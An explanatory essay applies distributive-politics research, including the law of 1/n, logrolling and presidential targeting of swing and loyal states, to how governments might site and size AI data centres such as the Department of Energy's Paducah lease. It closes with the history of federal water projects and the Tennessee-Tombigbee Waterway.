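# How distributive politics could shape where and why governments build AI compute

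## What is distributive politics, and what AI compute do governments build?

In April 2025 the US Department of Energy listed 16 of its own sites as possible hosts for artificial intelligence (AI) data centres in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The department owns large tracts of land around its laboratories and former nuclear plants, and it cited the existing energy infrastructure and the chance of fast permits for new power stations. In July it selected four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) described the four as well situated for large data centres and new power generation, but did not rank the 16 sites or explain why these four went ahead first.

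Several things could explain such a choice. These may be the best places to build. The government may have wanted new work for communities that grew up around plants it has since closed. Or politicians whose support mattered may have asked for the projects and got them. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same site, which is partly why the question is hard.

Distributive politics studies choices of this kind. Its evidence comes mostly from roads, dams, grants and other public spending, and very little of it concerns AI. But governments now own AI supercomputers, pay for time on machines that others own, lease out land for data centres and give their builders tax relief, all of which brings money to some places rather than others. The research can therefore help us judge whether governments will place and size these facilities to reward districts, regions and allies, or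 to meet strategic and safety needs. It can do so only by inference, because data centres differ from the projects it has mostly covered.

### Distributive politics and patronage

Distributive politics is the politics of programmes whose benefits a government can divide among places. *Distributive Politics Around the World* (Golden and Min, 2013), a review of more than 150 studies from outside the United States, gives the standard account, in which the benefits fall on a small area and all voters pay a little of the cost. It credits the idea to *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981). A harbour fits this account because the port city gets the trade while taxpayers in every other city help pay for the dredging. A state pension does not, because it goes to pensioners wherever they live.

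This arrangement gives each place a reason to want projects that it would never buy with its own money, but it does not always lead to bad projects. *Distributive Policy Making as a Source of Inefficiency in Representative Democracies* examines three accounts of how legislatures choose local projects. Only one of them can produce a choice that is inefficient in the strict economic sense, meaning that another choice would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. How often legislatures overbuild in practice is an empirical question.

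Patronage here means placing or sizing a project to win or reward political support, which is commonly called "pork barrel" spending. Golden and Min use both terms more narrowly. They use "patronage" for benefits given to individuals in return for loyalty, such as a government job that the holder would lose if the party lost office, and "pork barrel" for local projects that politicians hand out on partisan grounds. By their definitions, a data centre chosen for political reasons would be pork. The wider meaning of patronage suits AI compute better, because politicians can use a single campus to reward both a district's voters and the firm that builds there.

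A government that wants to win votes has reason to build where voters are undecided, while one that wants to reward its supporters will build where it is already strong. Golden and Min call this choice between "swing" and "core" voters arguably the most precise theoretical question in the field. Because a government may favor either group, counting projects in the ruling party's territory cannot settle whether patronage is at work. Electoral rules also matter. Golden and Min cite a finding that German legislators who represent a single district choose parliamentary committees that can deliver local projects, while those elected from party lists choose committees that deal with general policy.

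Politics can influence both where a facility goes (siting) and how large it is (sizing). A government can put a data centre in an excellent place and still make it twice as large as needed. It can also split one sensible facility into five small ones so that five regions each get one.

Regional policy also sends public money to particular places, often the same ones, but the government says in advance what qualifies a place, perhaps high unemployment or the loss of a large employer, and applies the test to its opponents' territory as well as its own. Similarly, Golden and Min report that Stokes and colleagues define an allocation as "nonprogrammatic" when the government does not make its criteria fully public. Public jobs, for example, are patronage if the government picks recipients by party, but ordinary economic policy if it is hiring to lift the country out of a slump. Corruption differs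 from patronage in that an official takes a private benefit, such as a bribe or a stake in the developer, in exchange for the decision. Patronage is usually legal, and politicians tend to advertise it.

The explanations overlap at Paducah. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the developers of a data centre campus there in July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of revitalising communities around former department sites, which is a regional-policy argument. The department also cited transmission capacity, water, fibre and land, which are engineering reasons. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said, "I personally advocated with the Secretary to help make the project happen." His lobbying doesn't prove patronage, because legislators lobby for good projects as readily as for bad ones.

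To detect patronage, a researcher has to estimate where projects would go on their merits and then look for departures from that baseline. Golden and Min make this point about public spending in general. Kramon and Posner, who study ethnic favouritism in Africa, find that the groups that seem to benefit vary markedly with the kind of spending measured. A region that gets no data centre may therefore still be favoured in other spending, such as highways.

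### What AI compute consists of

AI compute means the chips, buildings and power supply that developers use to train and run AI models. The chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and Nvidia makes most of them. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

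Developers usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), the rate at which it can draw electricity. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, that was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, or more than 200 MW of computing capacity. A megawatt figure can be misleading unless it is clear whether it covers the chips or the whole site. According to Epoch AI, a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because other server parts and the rest of the building also use electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic as the largest in November 2026. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW, compared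 with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego.

Most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. That hardware costs much the same all over the world, so cheap land or labour in one region makes little difference to the total. Because so much of the money goes on equipment, the host region receives only part of the announced investment. At Paducah, the Department of Energy expects more than $100 billion of private investment to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or over $160 million per permanent job. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, notes that tax revenue can be substantial, though tax concessions often cancel part or all of it. Politicians therefore gain mainly from the construction work and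 the tax base.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, over weeks or months, by passing very large amounts of data through it. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication, which favours one big campus, while a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. But Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, cite reports that Google and OpenAI have each trained a model across several sites, and they expect more companies to do so as power runs short. If training is becoming easier to split, a government that wants to give every region a share of AI compute will face fewer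 technical obstacles.

### Four forms of government support

Governments support AI compute in four main ways, which leave very different amounts of room for a legislature.

Government ownership is the form most like a traditional public work. Taxpayers pay for the machine, an agency decides which of its laboratories will house it, and the legislature approves the money, which in the United States happens through annual appropriations. One example is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that cost about $600 million, according to Pilz and colleagues. It was the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025, but Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists it at less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the largest known company machine at the time.

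A government can instead buy time on a computer that somebody else builds and operates. The builder proposes a site as part of its bid, a public body picks among the bids, and legislatures approve the budgets that pay for the time. The European Union is doing this with its "AI gigafactories", large AI data centres that it will help to fund. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, asks private consortia to set up the facilities, and public bodies will then buy access time from them. In November 2026 the organisers moved one of the two deadlines to February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budget procedures.

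Leasing public land reduces the legislature's role further. The developer pays for the buildings and chips, and the agency that holds the land picks the site and the developer. US agencies generally lease under powers that Congress has already granted, so individual deals do not normally need a vote. At Paducah, the only outstanding approval the Department of Energy mentioned was a state utility commission's consent to the power contract. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports a similar deal in South Carolina, where the department's nuclear security agency has chosen the company Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for an AI data centre with 2 GW of its own generation.

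Such a lease may cost the treasury little cash but can be worth a lot to the developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, using a financial model, that a one-year delay costs a typical 100 MW data centre in the United States about $543 million over its life. An agency that offers land with nearby power and quick permits is therefore giving the developer something valuable, even when no subsidy appears in any budget.

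When governments offer subsidies or tax relief, the company chooses the site. A legislature typically votes once to create a general exemption or fund, which any project that meets the conditions can then claim. Local councils may also approve concessions for a single project. Other taxpayers make up the lost revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax incentives are worth about $338 million for the same 100 MW data centre, which they value at roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. Arizona currently offers tax breaks for new data centres, though Tran reports that Governor Katie Hobbs has pledged to eliminate them.

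These differences affect how well the older research applies. Much of the theory describes legislators who vote on one another's projects. That fits ownership well but leasing badly, because a department decides whether to lease, and a legislator who wants the project has to persuade the secretary, as Barr said he did.

### How much AI compute governments influence

Private firms build most AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and the true public share may well be lower because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies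 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, more than a thousand times the price of El Capitan. Distributive politics is a theory of public spending, so it explains little about projects where a company chooses the site and pays the full cost.

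Ownership is a poor guide to government influence, though. Pilz and colleagues count a company's project as part-public only if a government supplies more than a quarter of the funding. Paducah, which would use private money and federal land, would therefore count as wholly private. Yet its planned 1.8 GW would make it larger than any data centre that Epoch AI found in operation in November 2026, even allowing for differences in how the two figures measure power. Nvidia made around 15 per cent of its 2025 AI sales to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI believes that companies own most of these projects. Patronage could affect any project where a government picks the site, provides the land or pays part of the cost, whoever owns the chips.

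## Why do legislatures spread projects out and build them too large?

Weingast and colleagues predicted that a district will ask for too large a local project when it pays only 1/n of the cost, and that the excess grows with n, the number of districts sharing the cost. Political scientists call this prediction the law of 1/n.

### The arithmetic of shared costs

In a simple example, ten districts share all public costs equally. A facility that costs x million dollars gives its host district benefits worth 2x − x²/200 million dollars and gives the other nine districts nothing. The first million dollars buys almost two million dollars of benefits, and each further million buys a little less.

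If the host had to pay the whole cost, it would keep building until another million dollars bought exactly a million dollars of benefits. The benefit from one more million is 2 − x/100, which equals 1 when x is 100. A facility of that size costs $100 million and yields $150 million, for a net gain of $50 million, the largest possible at any size.

When all ten districts share the cost, the host pays only 10 cents of each dollar, so it gains from any expansion that returns it more than 10 cents per dollar spent. It prefers the size at which 2 − x/100 = 0.1, or x = 190. The facility then costs $190 million and yields $199.5 million in benefits, so the net gain shrinks to $9.5 million. The last $90 million adds only $49.5 million in benefits.

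With n districts, the preferred size is 200 − 100/n, which is 150 for two districts, 190 for ten and 199 for a hundred. Most of the overbuilding in this example therefore appears as soon as a few districts share the bill.

Now suppose the legislature gives every district a facility of 190. Each district pays a tenth of the $1,900 million total, or $190 million, and receives $199.5 million in benefits. Every legislator votes yes, because the package beats having no facilities. But it is inefficient in the strict economic sense, since all ten districts would be better off with facilities of 100, gaining $50 million each. No district will cut back alone, because shrinking its own facility from 190 to 100 would save it $9 million in taxes but lose it $49.5 million in benefits.

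The vote limits this kind of overbuilding, because the package passes only if the projects are still worth more to the districts than they cost. If the benefits were 1.5x − x²/200, each district would ask for a facility of 140, pay $140 million and get back $112 million, so all ten would reject the package.

### Do larger legislatures spend more?

A direct test of the law would compare the actual size of projects with their efficient size, which researchers rarely know. Most researchers have instead tested whether governments with more legislators spend more. *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Knight, 2003) reviews studies of American cities and states, and of whole countries, that found this relationship. It also reports Robert Inman's estimate that Congress would have spent almost 50 per cent less on grants if its members had counted the full tax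 cost.

*The Law of 1/n Revisited* (Crowley, 2019) is less favourable, describing the results of the many tests as mixed. Crowley's own analysis of US state legislatures from 1962 to 2014 found that spending rises with the number of seats, but that each extra seat adds less than the last, especially in the lower chamber. He argues that a bill with something for everybody becomes harder to assemble as the legislature grows. That may be right, but spending per district also levels off in the ten-district example, where assembling the bill involves no difficulty, so the fading effect doesn't show on its own that the difficulty of bargaining is responsible.

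The law can also fail in theory. *Distributive Politics and the Law of 1/n* (Primo and Snyder, 2008) shows that it depends on what kind of good the project provides. To see one reason, suppose each of the ten districts in the example is split in two. A host now pays a twentieth of the cost instead of a tenth, which encourages it to ask for more. But if half the facility's users now live across the new boundary, the host also gets only half the benefit. The two changes cancel out, so it still asks for 190. If more than half the benefit spills over, it asks for less than before.

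Total spending is also a crude measure, because it includes schools, pensions and other things that have little to do with local projects. Better evidence comes from individual legislators, whose votes on road projects and requests for water projects respond to what their own districts gain and pay. This is stronger evidence for the incentive behind the law than for the claim that adding seats always adds spending.

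### Why a single large project fails

The same ten districts would reject the project if only one of them could have a facility. A single $190 million facility would cost each district $19 million. The host would come out $180.5 million ahead, but the other nine would get nothing for their money, so the proposal would lose by nine votes to one. Those nine would also vote down a $100 million facility, because each would still pay $10 million and get no benefit, even though the project would leave the country as a whole $50 million better off.

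*Equilibrium Impotence* (Wallis and Weingast, 2005) uses this reasoning to explain why the US federal government spent only about $60 million on transport between 1790 and 1860, while state and local governments spent more than $450 million. Voters everywhere wanted roads and canals, and the federal government usually had a budget surplus in peacetime. Legislators can often overcome opposition by logrolling, or trading votes so that all their projects pass together. Wallis and Weingast argue that this could not work for the largest projects, because one canal took so much of the budget that Congress could afford only one or two at a time. A narrow majority also had to worry that states left out of the bargain would secede.

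Congress could get round the problem by giving nearly every district something, an approach called universalism. More than two-thirds of the federal money, about $41 million, went to lighthouses, harbours, rivers and minor roads, mostly through bills that bundled many small works. These bills even funded the $2.1 million Delaware breakwater, in instalments. By contrast, Congress could not pass the individual parts of the Gallatin plan of 1808, which proposed eight major works for $20 million. An embargo and a war then strained the budget.

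States could also avoid this problem through benefit taxation, which charges each place in proportion to what it gains. In the ten-district example, the host would pay the full $100 million, so it would have no reason to ask for $190 million. The other nine districts would pay nothing and have no reason to object. Wallis and Weingast assume that a legislator whose district neither gains nor pays will vote yes. New York provided for a special tax on the counties along the Erie Canal in case tolls fell short. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois taxed property by its value, so that owners whose land gained most from a canal would pay most. The federal government could not do the same, because the Constitution required it to divide direct taxes among the states by population.

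Both levels of government could use taxless finance, in which the government backs bonds or grants land and expects the project to repay it. Taxpayers pay nothing at first but carry the risk. Suppose the ten districts back bonds for a $100 million facility that has a 20 per cent chance of failing completely. Each district without the facility expects to lose $2 million, and will agree only if it expects at least that much in profits. If promoters convince it that the chance of failure is 5 per cent, its expected loss falls to $0.5 million and it will agree to a much smaller expected share of the profits. Optimistic forecasts therefore help promoters win votes. After Illinois got into difficulty with its debts, Governor Ford recalled that "probabilities wore the livery of certainty itself".

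Land grants worked in a similar way. The federal government gave away alternate strips of land along a route and expected the strips it kept to rise in price. Those strips had to more than double in value for the treasury to break even. Better transport raised land values but not the prices buyers paid at federal auctions after 1820, so the grants cost taxpayers money.

Wallis and Weingast classify $16.8 million of federal transport spending as taxless finance and only $1.9 million, about 3 per cent, as large projects funded by normal taxes. For the states, they can classify only the debts issued up to 1841. Of these, $53 million relied on benefit taxation and $133 million on taxless finance, including $53 million for banks.

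The figures fit the theory well, though partly because of how Wallis and Weingast sort them. They treat the Cumberland Road, the largest single federal project at $6.8 million, as taxless because money from land sales paid for it. But land sales were an ordinary source of federal income. If the road counts as a large project paid for from general revenue, that category's share rises from 3 to about 14 per cent. Presidents also vetoed several transport bills on constitutional grounds, but Wallis and Weingast argue that this doesn't explain the low federal total. The major vetoed bills, they say, would have shared money among the states by formula, so even without the vetoes there would have been no national system of large works.

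### Something for everyone, or a bare majority?

It isn't obvious why legislators would give every district a facility. Six of the ten districts could outvote the other four, build six facilities of 190 and make all ten districts pay. Each of the six would then gain $85.5 million, compared with $9.5 million when every district has a facility. Each of the other four would lose $114 million.

Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, uses uncertainty to explain why a majority doesn't keep all the projects for itself. Before bargaining starts, none of the ten legislators knows who will be in the majority of six. Each has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $85.5 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $114 million, an average gain of $5.7 million. A rule that every district gets a facility guarantees each $9.5 million, so all ten prefer the rule. The argument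 weakens when legislators can tell in advance who will win. As Wallis and Weingast acknowledge, a party with a secure majority can limit the rule to its own members.

David Baron and John Ferejohn reached a different result in 1989 by considering who writes the proposal. In Knight's simplified version, one legislator proposes a budget, the others vote on it without amendment, and nobody gets anything if it fails. The proposer seeks just enough votes to win and spends as little as possible to get them. With the ten districts, the proposer needs five partners and gives each a facility barely large enough to make up for that district's taxes. The table compares the outcomes in millions of dollars.

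| How the districts decide | Facilities built | Gain or loss for each district | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own | Ten of 100 | +50 | 500 |
| All share the cost and all get one | Ten of 190 | +9.5 | 95 |
| Six outvote four | Six of 190 | +85.5 for six, −114 for four | 57 |
| One proposer buys five votes | One of 186, five of 13 | +174 for the proposer, 0 for five, −25 for four | 73 |

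In the full model, if the first budget fails, the legislature tries again with a new, randomly chosen proposer, so partners can hold out for more. *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2009) gives a formula for how a fixed sum is divided. In a legislature of 101 patient members, the proposer still keeps just over half, fifty partners get about 1 per cent each, and the other fifty get nothing. If members can amend the proposal, the money spreads more widely.

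Universalism therefore leads to many oversized projects across the country, while bargaining leads to less total building, most of it where the proposer wants it.

### When the whole country benefits

In the examples so far, only the host district benefits. But many public projects serve everyone, wherever they are built. A fighter aircraft defends the whole country, but building it raises incomes only where the work is done. *Samuelson Meets Federalism* (Brueckner, Craig and Lee, 2019) examines this case.

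In the model, public production of aircraft takes workers from private firms and raises local wages, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. If every district produces an equal share, each district's extra wages equal its part of the extra wage bill, so legislators vote for the efficient amount. But a bare majority can give its own districts larger shares. Those districts then gain more in wages than they pay in extra tax, so the aircraft look cheaper to their legislators than they are, and the majority votes for too many.

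In an example with 15 districts from Brueckner and colleagues, the winning eight each take 10.6 per cent of production, compared with an equal share of 6.7 per cent, and the other seven get 2.2 per cent each. The eight then buy 8.8 per cent more of the good than is efficient. In the earlier example, each facility was 90 per cent too large. Both sets of numbers are illustrations. Under the law of 1/n, districts overbuild even when they all get equal shares, whereas here the excess comes from unequal shares.

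The authors tested the idea on 2,627 US federal grant programmes from 1983 to 2010. They found that spending was much more concentrated than their model predicts. The median state typically received around half of 1 per cent of a programme's money, compared with about 2 per cent under an equal split. With most states getting so little, the model implies that spreading the money more widely should win support and increase the total. Consistent with this, a 1 per cent fall in concentration across states was associated with a 1.28 per cent rise in programme spending.

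That association shrinks by two-thirds when the analysis accounts for how many states received money. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a programme with a bigger budget can afford to reach more places. The study provides stronger evidence for the view that location affects political support than for the prediction about a bare majority.

### Do presidents favour loyal or contested places?

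If the proposer does best, it matters who the proposer is. Berry and colleagues argue that in the United States it is the president, who has had to send Congress a complete budget since 1921. Agencies under the president also choose many of the recipients after Congress approves the money.

The spending data suggest that presidents do not use this power to restrain local favouritism. Some scholars expect them to, because the whole country elects them. The law professor Steven Calabresi, quoted in Kriner and Reeves's *The Particularistic President*, calls the president "our only constitutional backstop" against such favouritism.

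Berry and colleagues tracked federal spending in all 435 congressional districts from 1984 to 2004, excluding defence and broad programmes that pay by formula, such as Social Security. A district received 4 to 5 per cent more, or about $27 million a year, when its representative belonged to the president's party. Districts whose representatives had won narrowly received about 8 per cent more. Committee chairs' districts received nothing extra, although earlier researchers had expected them to do well. The published version, by Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), covers 24 years and again finds no committee influence, with mixed evidence on whether the majority party in Congress gains.

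Because the 2009 study compares each district with itself over time, fixed features such as a large university cannot explain the result. But of the 979 times a district moved into or out of the president's party, 760 followed a change of president. A new president also brings new policies, which may suit the voters of those districts. *Partisanship and the Allocation of Federal Spending* (Dynes and Huber, 2015) uses tests designed to separate favours to legislators from policies that benefit like-minded voters.

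Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism and Divide-the-Dollar Politics*, looked at federal grants to counties from 1984 to 2008 and found that presidents favour both swing states and states that strongly support their party. In 2008, half of Americans lived in counties that received more than $428 million in grants. A county at that level could expect an extra $28.3 million if its state had strongly supported the president's party, $17.0 million if it was in a swing state, and $8.6 million if its representative was from the president's party.

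Loyal states did equally well every year, but the swing-state bonus roughly doubled in election years, from $13.5 million to $27.8 million, and reached $35.6 million when the president was running for re-election. Within swing states, the counties that reliably backed the president's party got more than their neighbours, which suggests that presidents reward loyal places even in contested states.

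Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa (2006), in *Allocating the US Federal Budget to the States*, found that loyal states received more federal money but swing states did not. They studied total federal spending by state, which includes a lot of money that presidents cannot easily redirect, so a modest swing-state effect on grants might not show up.

Fu (2023), in *Particularism or Policy?*, raises a more serious objection to the finding about loyal states. When he reanalysed the county data and compared grants from the same agency, the advantage of loyal states disappeared. Presidents were putting more money through agencies that matched their priorities, and those agencies happened to spend more in places that supported the president. For example, a president who expands urban transit will send money to cities however they vote. Kriner and Reeves had themselves interpreted the steady bonus for loyal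 states as a sign of policy goals more than electoral ones.

Fu's argument explains the swing-state bonus less well, because there is no obvious reason for a policy priority to surge in competitive states just before an election. Two other findings also point to political targeting. *All the President's Senators* (2017) found that states gained grants when they had senators from the president's party, but found no similar effect on retirement and disability payments, which politicians cannot steer. Kriner and Reeves found strong evidence that Barack Obama favoured swing areas in disaster declarations, which the president decides alone. There is stronger evidence that presidents target contested places before elections than that they set out to reward loyal ones.

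### What the models predict for AI compute

None of these researchers studied AI compute, so the predictions below are inferences.

Government-owned machines come closest to the ten-district example. A host district would probably want a larger machine than the work requires, because its own taxpayers pay so little of the price. Most of the money buys chips made elsewhere, so the local benefits are low, but a district that gets back 30 cents of each dollar spent still gains from a bigger machine if it pays only 10 cents. Low local benefits weaken universalism more than they weaken this incentive. If all ten districts got such a machine, each would pay a dollar for every 30 cents of local benefit, and the package would fail unless legislators also valued what the machines did for the country.

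A project's size also affects how a legislature can fund it. A legislature could fund several machines like El Capitan and spread them around. A one-gigawatt site costs about 70 times as much as one of those machines and is more like the Erie Canal. If Wallis and Weingast are right, Congress would struggle to pay for such a site from general revenue and would be more likely to divide the money among smaller facilities or support the large one without current taxes.

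Leasing federal land fits the second course. Like a canal bond, a lease requires little tax money now but may leave taxpayers with costs if the developer fails. A simpler explanation for leasing, however, is that private companies already have the money to build. State tax relief can recreate the shared-cost problem on a smaller scale, since taxpayers across the state replace the lost revenue while one county gets the construction work.

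If legislators treat AI compute as a national good, like defence, the model of Brueckner and colleagues suggests that a majority would steer it towards their own districts and buy somewhat too much. The effect should be weaker than for aircraft factories, because a data centre employs few people once it is running. Their model also assumes that spreading production evenly keeps costs down. For training large AI models, concentrating compute may be cheaper, in which case giving every region an equal share would also be wasteful.

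The research on presidents applies best to leases, where the same agency proposes and decides. It suggests that sites would tend to go to loyal or contested states, with more announcements in contested ones before elections. But the effects in the county study were only about 2 to 8 per cent of grant money, spread over many programmes. A data centre goes entirely to one place, so we can't use those percentages to estimate how often politics would change which site is chosen.

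Fu's result also affects how to test for favouritism. The Department of Energy can lease out only the land it inherited from earlier governments. If its data centres cluster in states that support the president, that may be because its land is there. A fair test would compare the sites it chose with the others it could have offered.

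## How far did politics decide which federal water projects were built?

Federal water projects are a good test of these theories because the agencies that build them also estimate what each one is worth. Researchers can therefore check whether Congress funded the most valuable projects or those with the strongest political connections.

### How a dam or canal got built

A project usually began when a local sponsor, such as a state or a port authority, asked its member of Congress for a federal study. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation handled most of these projects. The Corps built harbours, canals and flood defences throughout the country, and the Bureau built irrigation dams in the West.

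The agency drew up a plan and compared its expected benefits with its costs. The Corps rarely recommends a project whose benefits fall short of its costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate*. But legislators could order another study if the result was unfavourable, and they did so twice for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal through Mississippi and Alabama known as the Tenn-Tom.

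The public works committees of the House and Senate then decided which projects to authorise and combined them in an omnibus bill, usually every two years. One such bill, from the mid-1980s, contained 167 projects, according to a U.S. Senate committee report. Because members voted on the whole list at once, these bills were well suited to logrolling. Southern Exposure's *Over A Barrel*, a critical account from about 1980, cites environmental lobbyists as saying that a member who wanted a project could not vote against a colleague's, "no matter how bad the project might be".

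A committee seat also helped a member get around the rules. Gene Snyder of Kentucky said he was "in the right place at the right time with the right friends" when he persuaded his colleagues on the House committee to add $700,000 to deal with a mudslide at a private housing development in Louisville. The Corps had no authority over the mudslide because there was no stream nearby.

Authorising a project did not fund it. According to Southern Exposure, about 400 authorised projects had never received construction funds. The president proposed a budget each year, and the appropriations subcommittees decided which projects to start and how quickly to fund them. The annual act gave the Corps one large sum for construction. The Corps divided it among projects after showing the committees its plans for each, as Judge Keady (1979) explains in his account of the Tenn-Tom in *Environmental Defense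 Fund, Inc. v. Alexander*.

A well-placed member could therefore help a project without a separate vote by the full Congress, and could also prevent one from being cancelled. President Nixon stopped work on the Cross-Florida Barge Canal in 1971, and Florida's governor, both its senators and 13 of its 15 representatives came to oppose finishing it. Yet the canal's opponents told Southern Exposure that William Chappell, a Florida member of the House subcommittee, was blocking its formal cancellation almost alone.

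### Did committee seats matter more than merit?

Arthur Maass gave the classic account of this system in *Muddy Waters* (1951). He argued that the Army Corps of Engineers, although part of the executive branch, answered more to congressional committees than to the president. This gave committee members influence over the engineers as well as the budget.

In *Pork Barrel Politics* (1974), John Ferejohn studied rivers and harbours legislation from 1947 to 1968. He found that states with members on the relevant committees received more projects than other states, especially if those members were senior or belonged to the majority party.

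We would expect this if committee members used their power to help their own states. But members from states with large rivers and busy ports also had more reason to join those committees. Their states might have received more projects anyway, because they had more places worth improving.

Hird (1991), in *The Political Economy of Pork*, argued that earlier researchers had measured legislators' influence without asking which projects the government would have funded on their merits. He analyzed proposed Corps projects and the funding recommendations of three institutions, accounting for each project's economic efficiency and for fairness, as well as for political influence.

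Hird found that pork-barrel politics affected which projects the Corps chose and significantly reduced efficiency. But efficiency and fairness were also prominent factors, and benefit-cost analysis improved the choices.

Other researchers have found weaker committee effects. According to *The influence of politics and institutional position on distributive policies*, Scott Adler's 2002 study of six congressional committees found that members of some committees won extra benefits for their districts, but members of the Public Works and Transportation Committee, which had the strongest reputation for pork, did not. Berry and colleagues likewise found no bonus for committee chairs in their broader study of federal spending. One possible reason is that a committee needs votes from the whole House, so it has to share projects with members outside it.

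Spending also varied with national conditions. In *The Politics and Economics of Pork Barrel Spending*, Del Rossi (1995) studied annual Corps spending from 1865 to 1988. Until 1920 it rose with industrialisation and economic development. After that it tended to rise when the economy was weak, which is consistent with governments using construction to create jobs. She also found evidence that the majority party influenced the level of spending.

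Many of the projects were useful. Scott Faber of American Rivers, a conservation group that often opposed the Corps, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Scott Faber* (2000) that the Corps's work, including many navigation and flood control projects, had produced significant benefits. The Corps also reviewed its traffic forecasts for major waterways. According to an extract published by the watchdog group PEER, 11 of the 15 forecasts that the Corps could readily compare with 1998 traffic were reasonably close or too low. This suggests that the Tenn-Tom's forecasts were unusually bad, though an accurate traffic forecast doesn't prove that a waterway was worth its cost.

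### The case of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway

The Tenn-Tom connects the Tennessee River to the Tombigbee, which leads to the port of Mobile on the Gulf of Mexico. It gives barges a shorter route to the sea than the Mississippi. Congress authorised it in 1946, but in 1951 the House Appropriations Committee concluded that it was not economically sound, and planning stopped.

The canal had powerful supporters by the time construction began in the early 1970s. Mississippi's Jamie Whitten and John Stennis pushed hard for it, as did members of Congress from both parties in Mississippi and Alabama, according to *Tenn-Tom Promises Benefits for Generations to Come*, from Senator Wicker's office. By about 1980, Whitten chaired the House Appropriations Committee and Tom Bevill of Alabama chaired its public works subcommittee. Stennis had until recently chaired the equivalent Senate subcommittee.

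The Corps justified the canal mainly by how much it would save shippers. In 1971 it estimated benefits of $1.60 for every dollar of cost and expected 8 million tons of traffic in the first year. According to Southern Exposure, the Corps estimated the cost at $390 million when construction started. By January 1976 the estimate had reached $1.36 billion. Design changes and inflation had contributed about equally to the early increases.

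The benefit-cost ratio fell to 1.08, which the head of the Corps called marginal but satisfactory. It stayed above one because the estimated dollar benefits had more than doubled. The new study forecast 28 million tons of traffic in the first year instead of 8 million, and most of the increase was coal. Oil prices had risen sharply since 1971, so a larger coal trade was plausible. But the justification for the canal now depended on shipments, many of which did not yet exist.

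GAO, Congress's auditor, later checked 17 of the largest shipments in the forecast (*To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway?*, 1981). The forecasters had expected all 17 to be moving by other routes by 1980 and to switch to the canal when it opened. Nine had not begun, and they accounted for more than three-quarters of the benefits in the sample. GAO thought the forecasting methods may have been too generous, but did not find enough evidence to say the shipments should have been left out in 1976. It also found coal companies that planned to use the canal but were missing from the forecast.

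The result also depended on the discount rate, the interest rate used to compare future benefits with money spent now. The Corps used 3.25 per cent, under a 1974 law that let some older projects keep a low rate. The rate for new projects in 1981 was 7.125 per cent.

GAO's figures allow a rough comparison of the two rates. The canal was expected to cost $1.96 billion to build and $11.2 million a year to run. With the construction cost spread over the canal's planned 50-year life, the total is about $91 million a year at the lower rate of 3.25 per cent and $155 million at the higher rate of 7.125 per cent. The Corps forecast annual benefits of $137 million, so the canal passes the test only at the lower rate. This calculation leaves out interest during construction, which would make both results worse.

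### Why it survived the courts and Congress

Environmental groups sued in 1971 and lost. They sued again in 1976, this time with the Louisville & Nashville Railroad, which expected to lose coal traffic to the canal. Among other things, they argued that the Corps had made the canal much wider than Congress had approved. The courts ruled this challenge came too late because the wider design had been public since at least 1971.

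The opponents did better on appeal. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Marsh*, Judge Reavley (1981) held that the Corps had broken environmental law by failing to study the effects of later changes, including the extra traffic. He ordered a new study and stopped work on parts of the canal until the study was finished. He also ruled that the Corps had no right to use the lower discount rate, because no official had properly confirmed that the states would pay their share.

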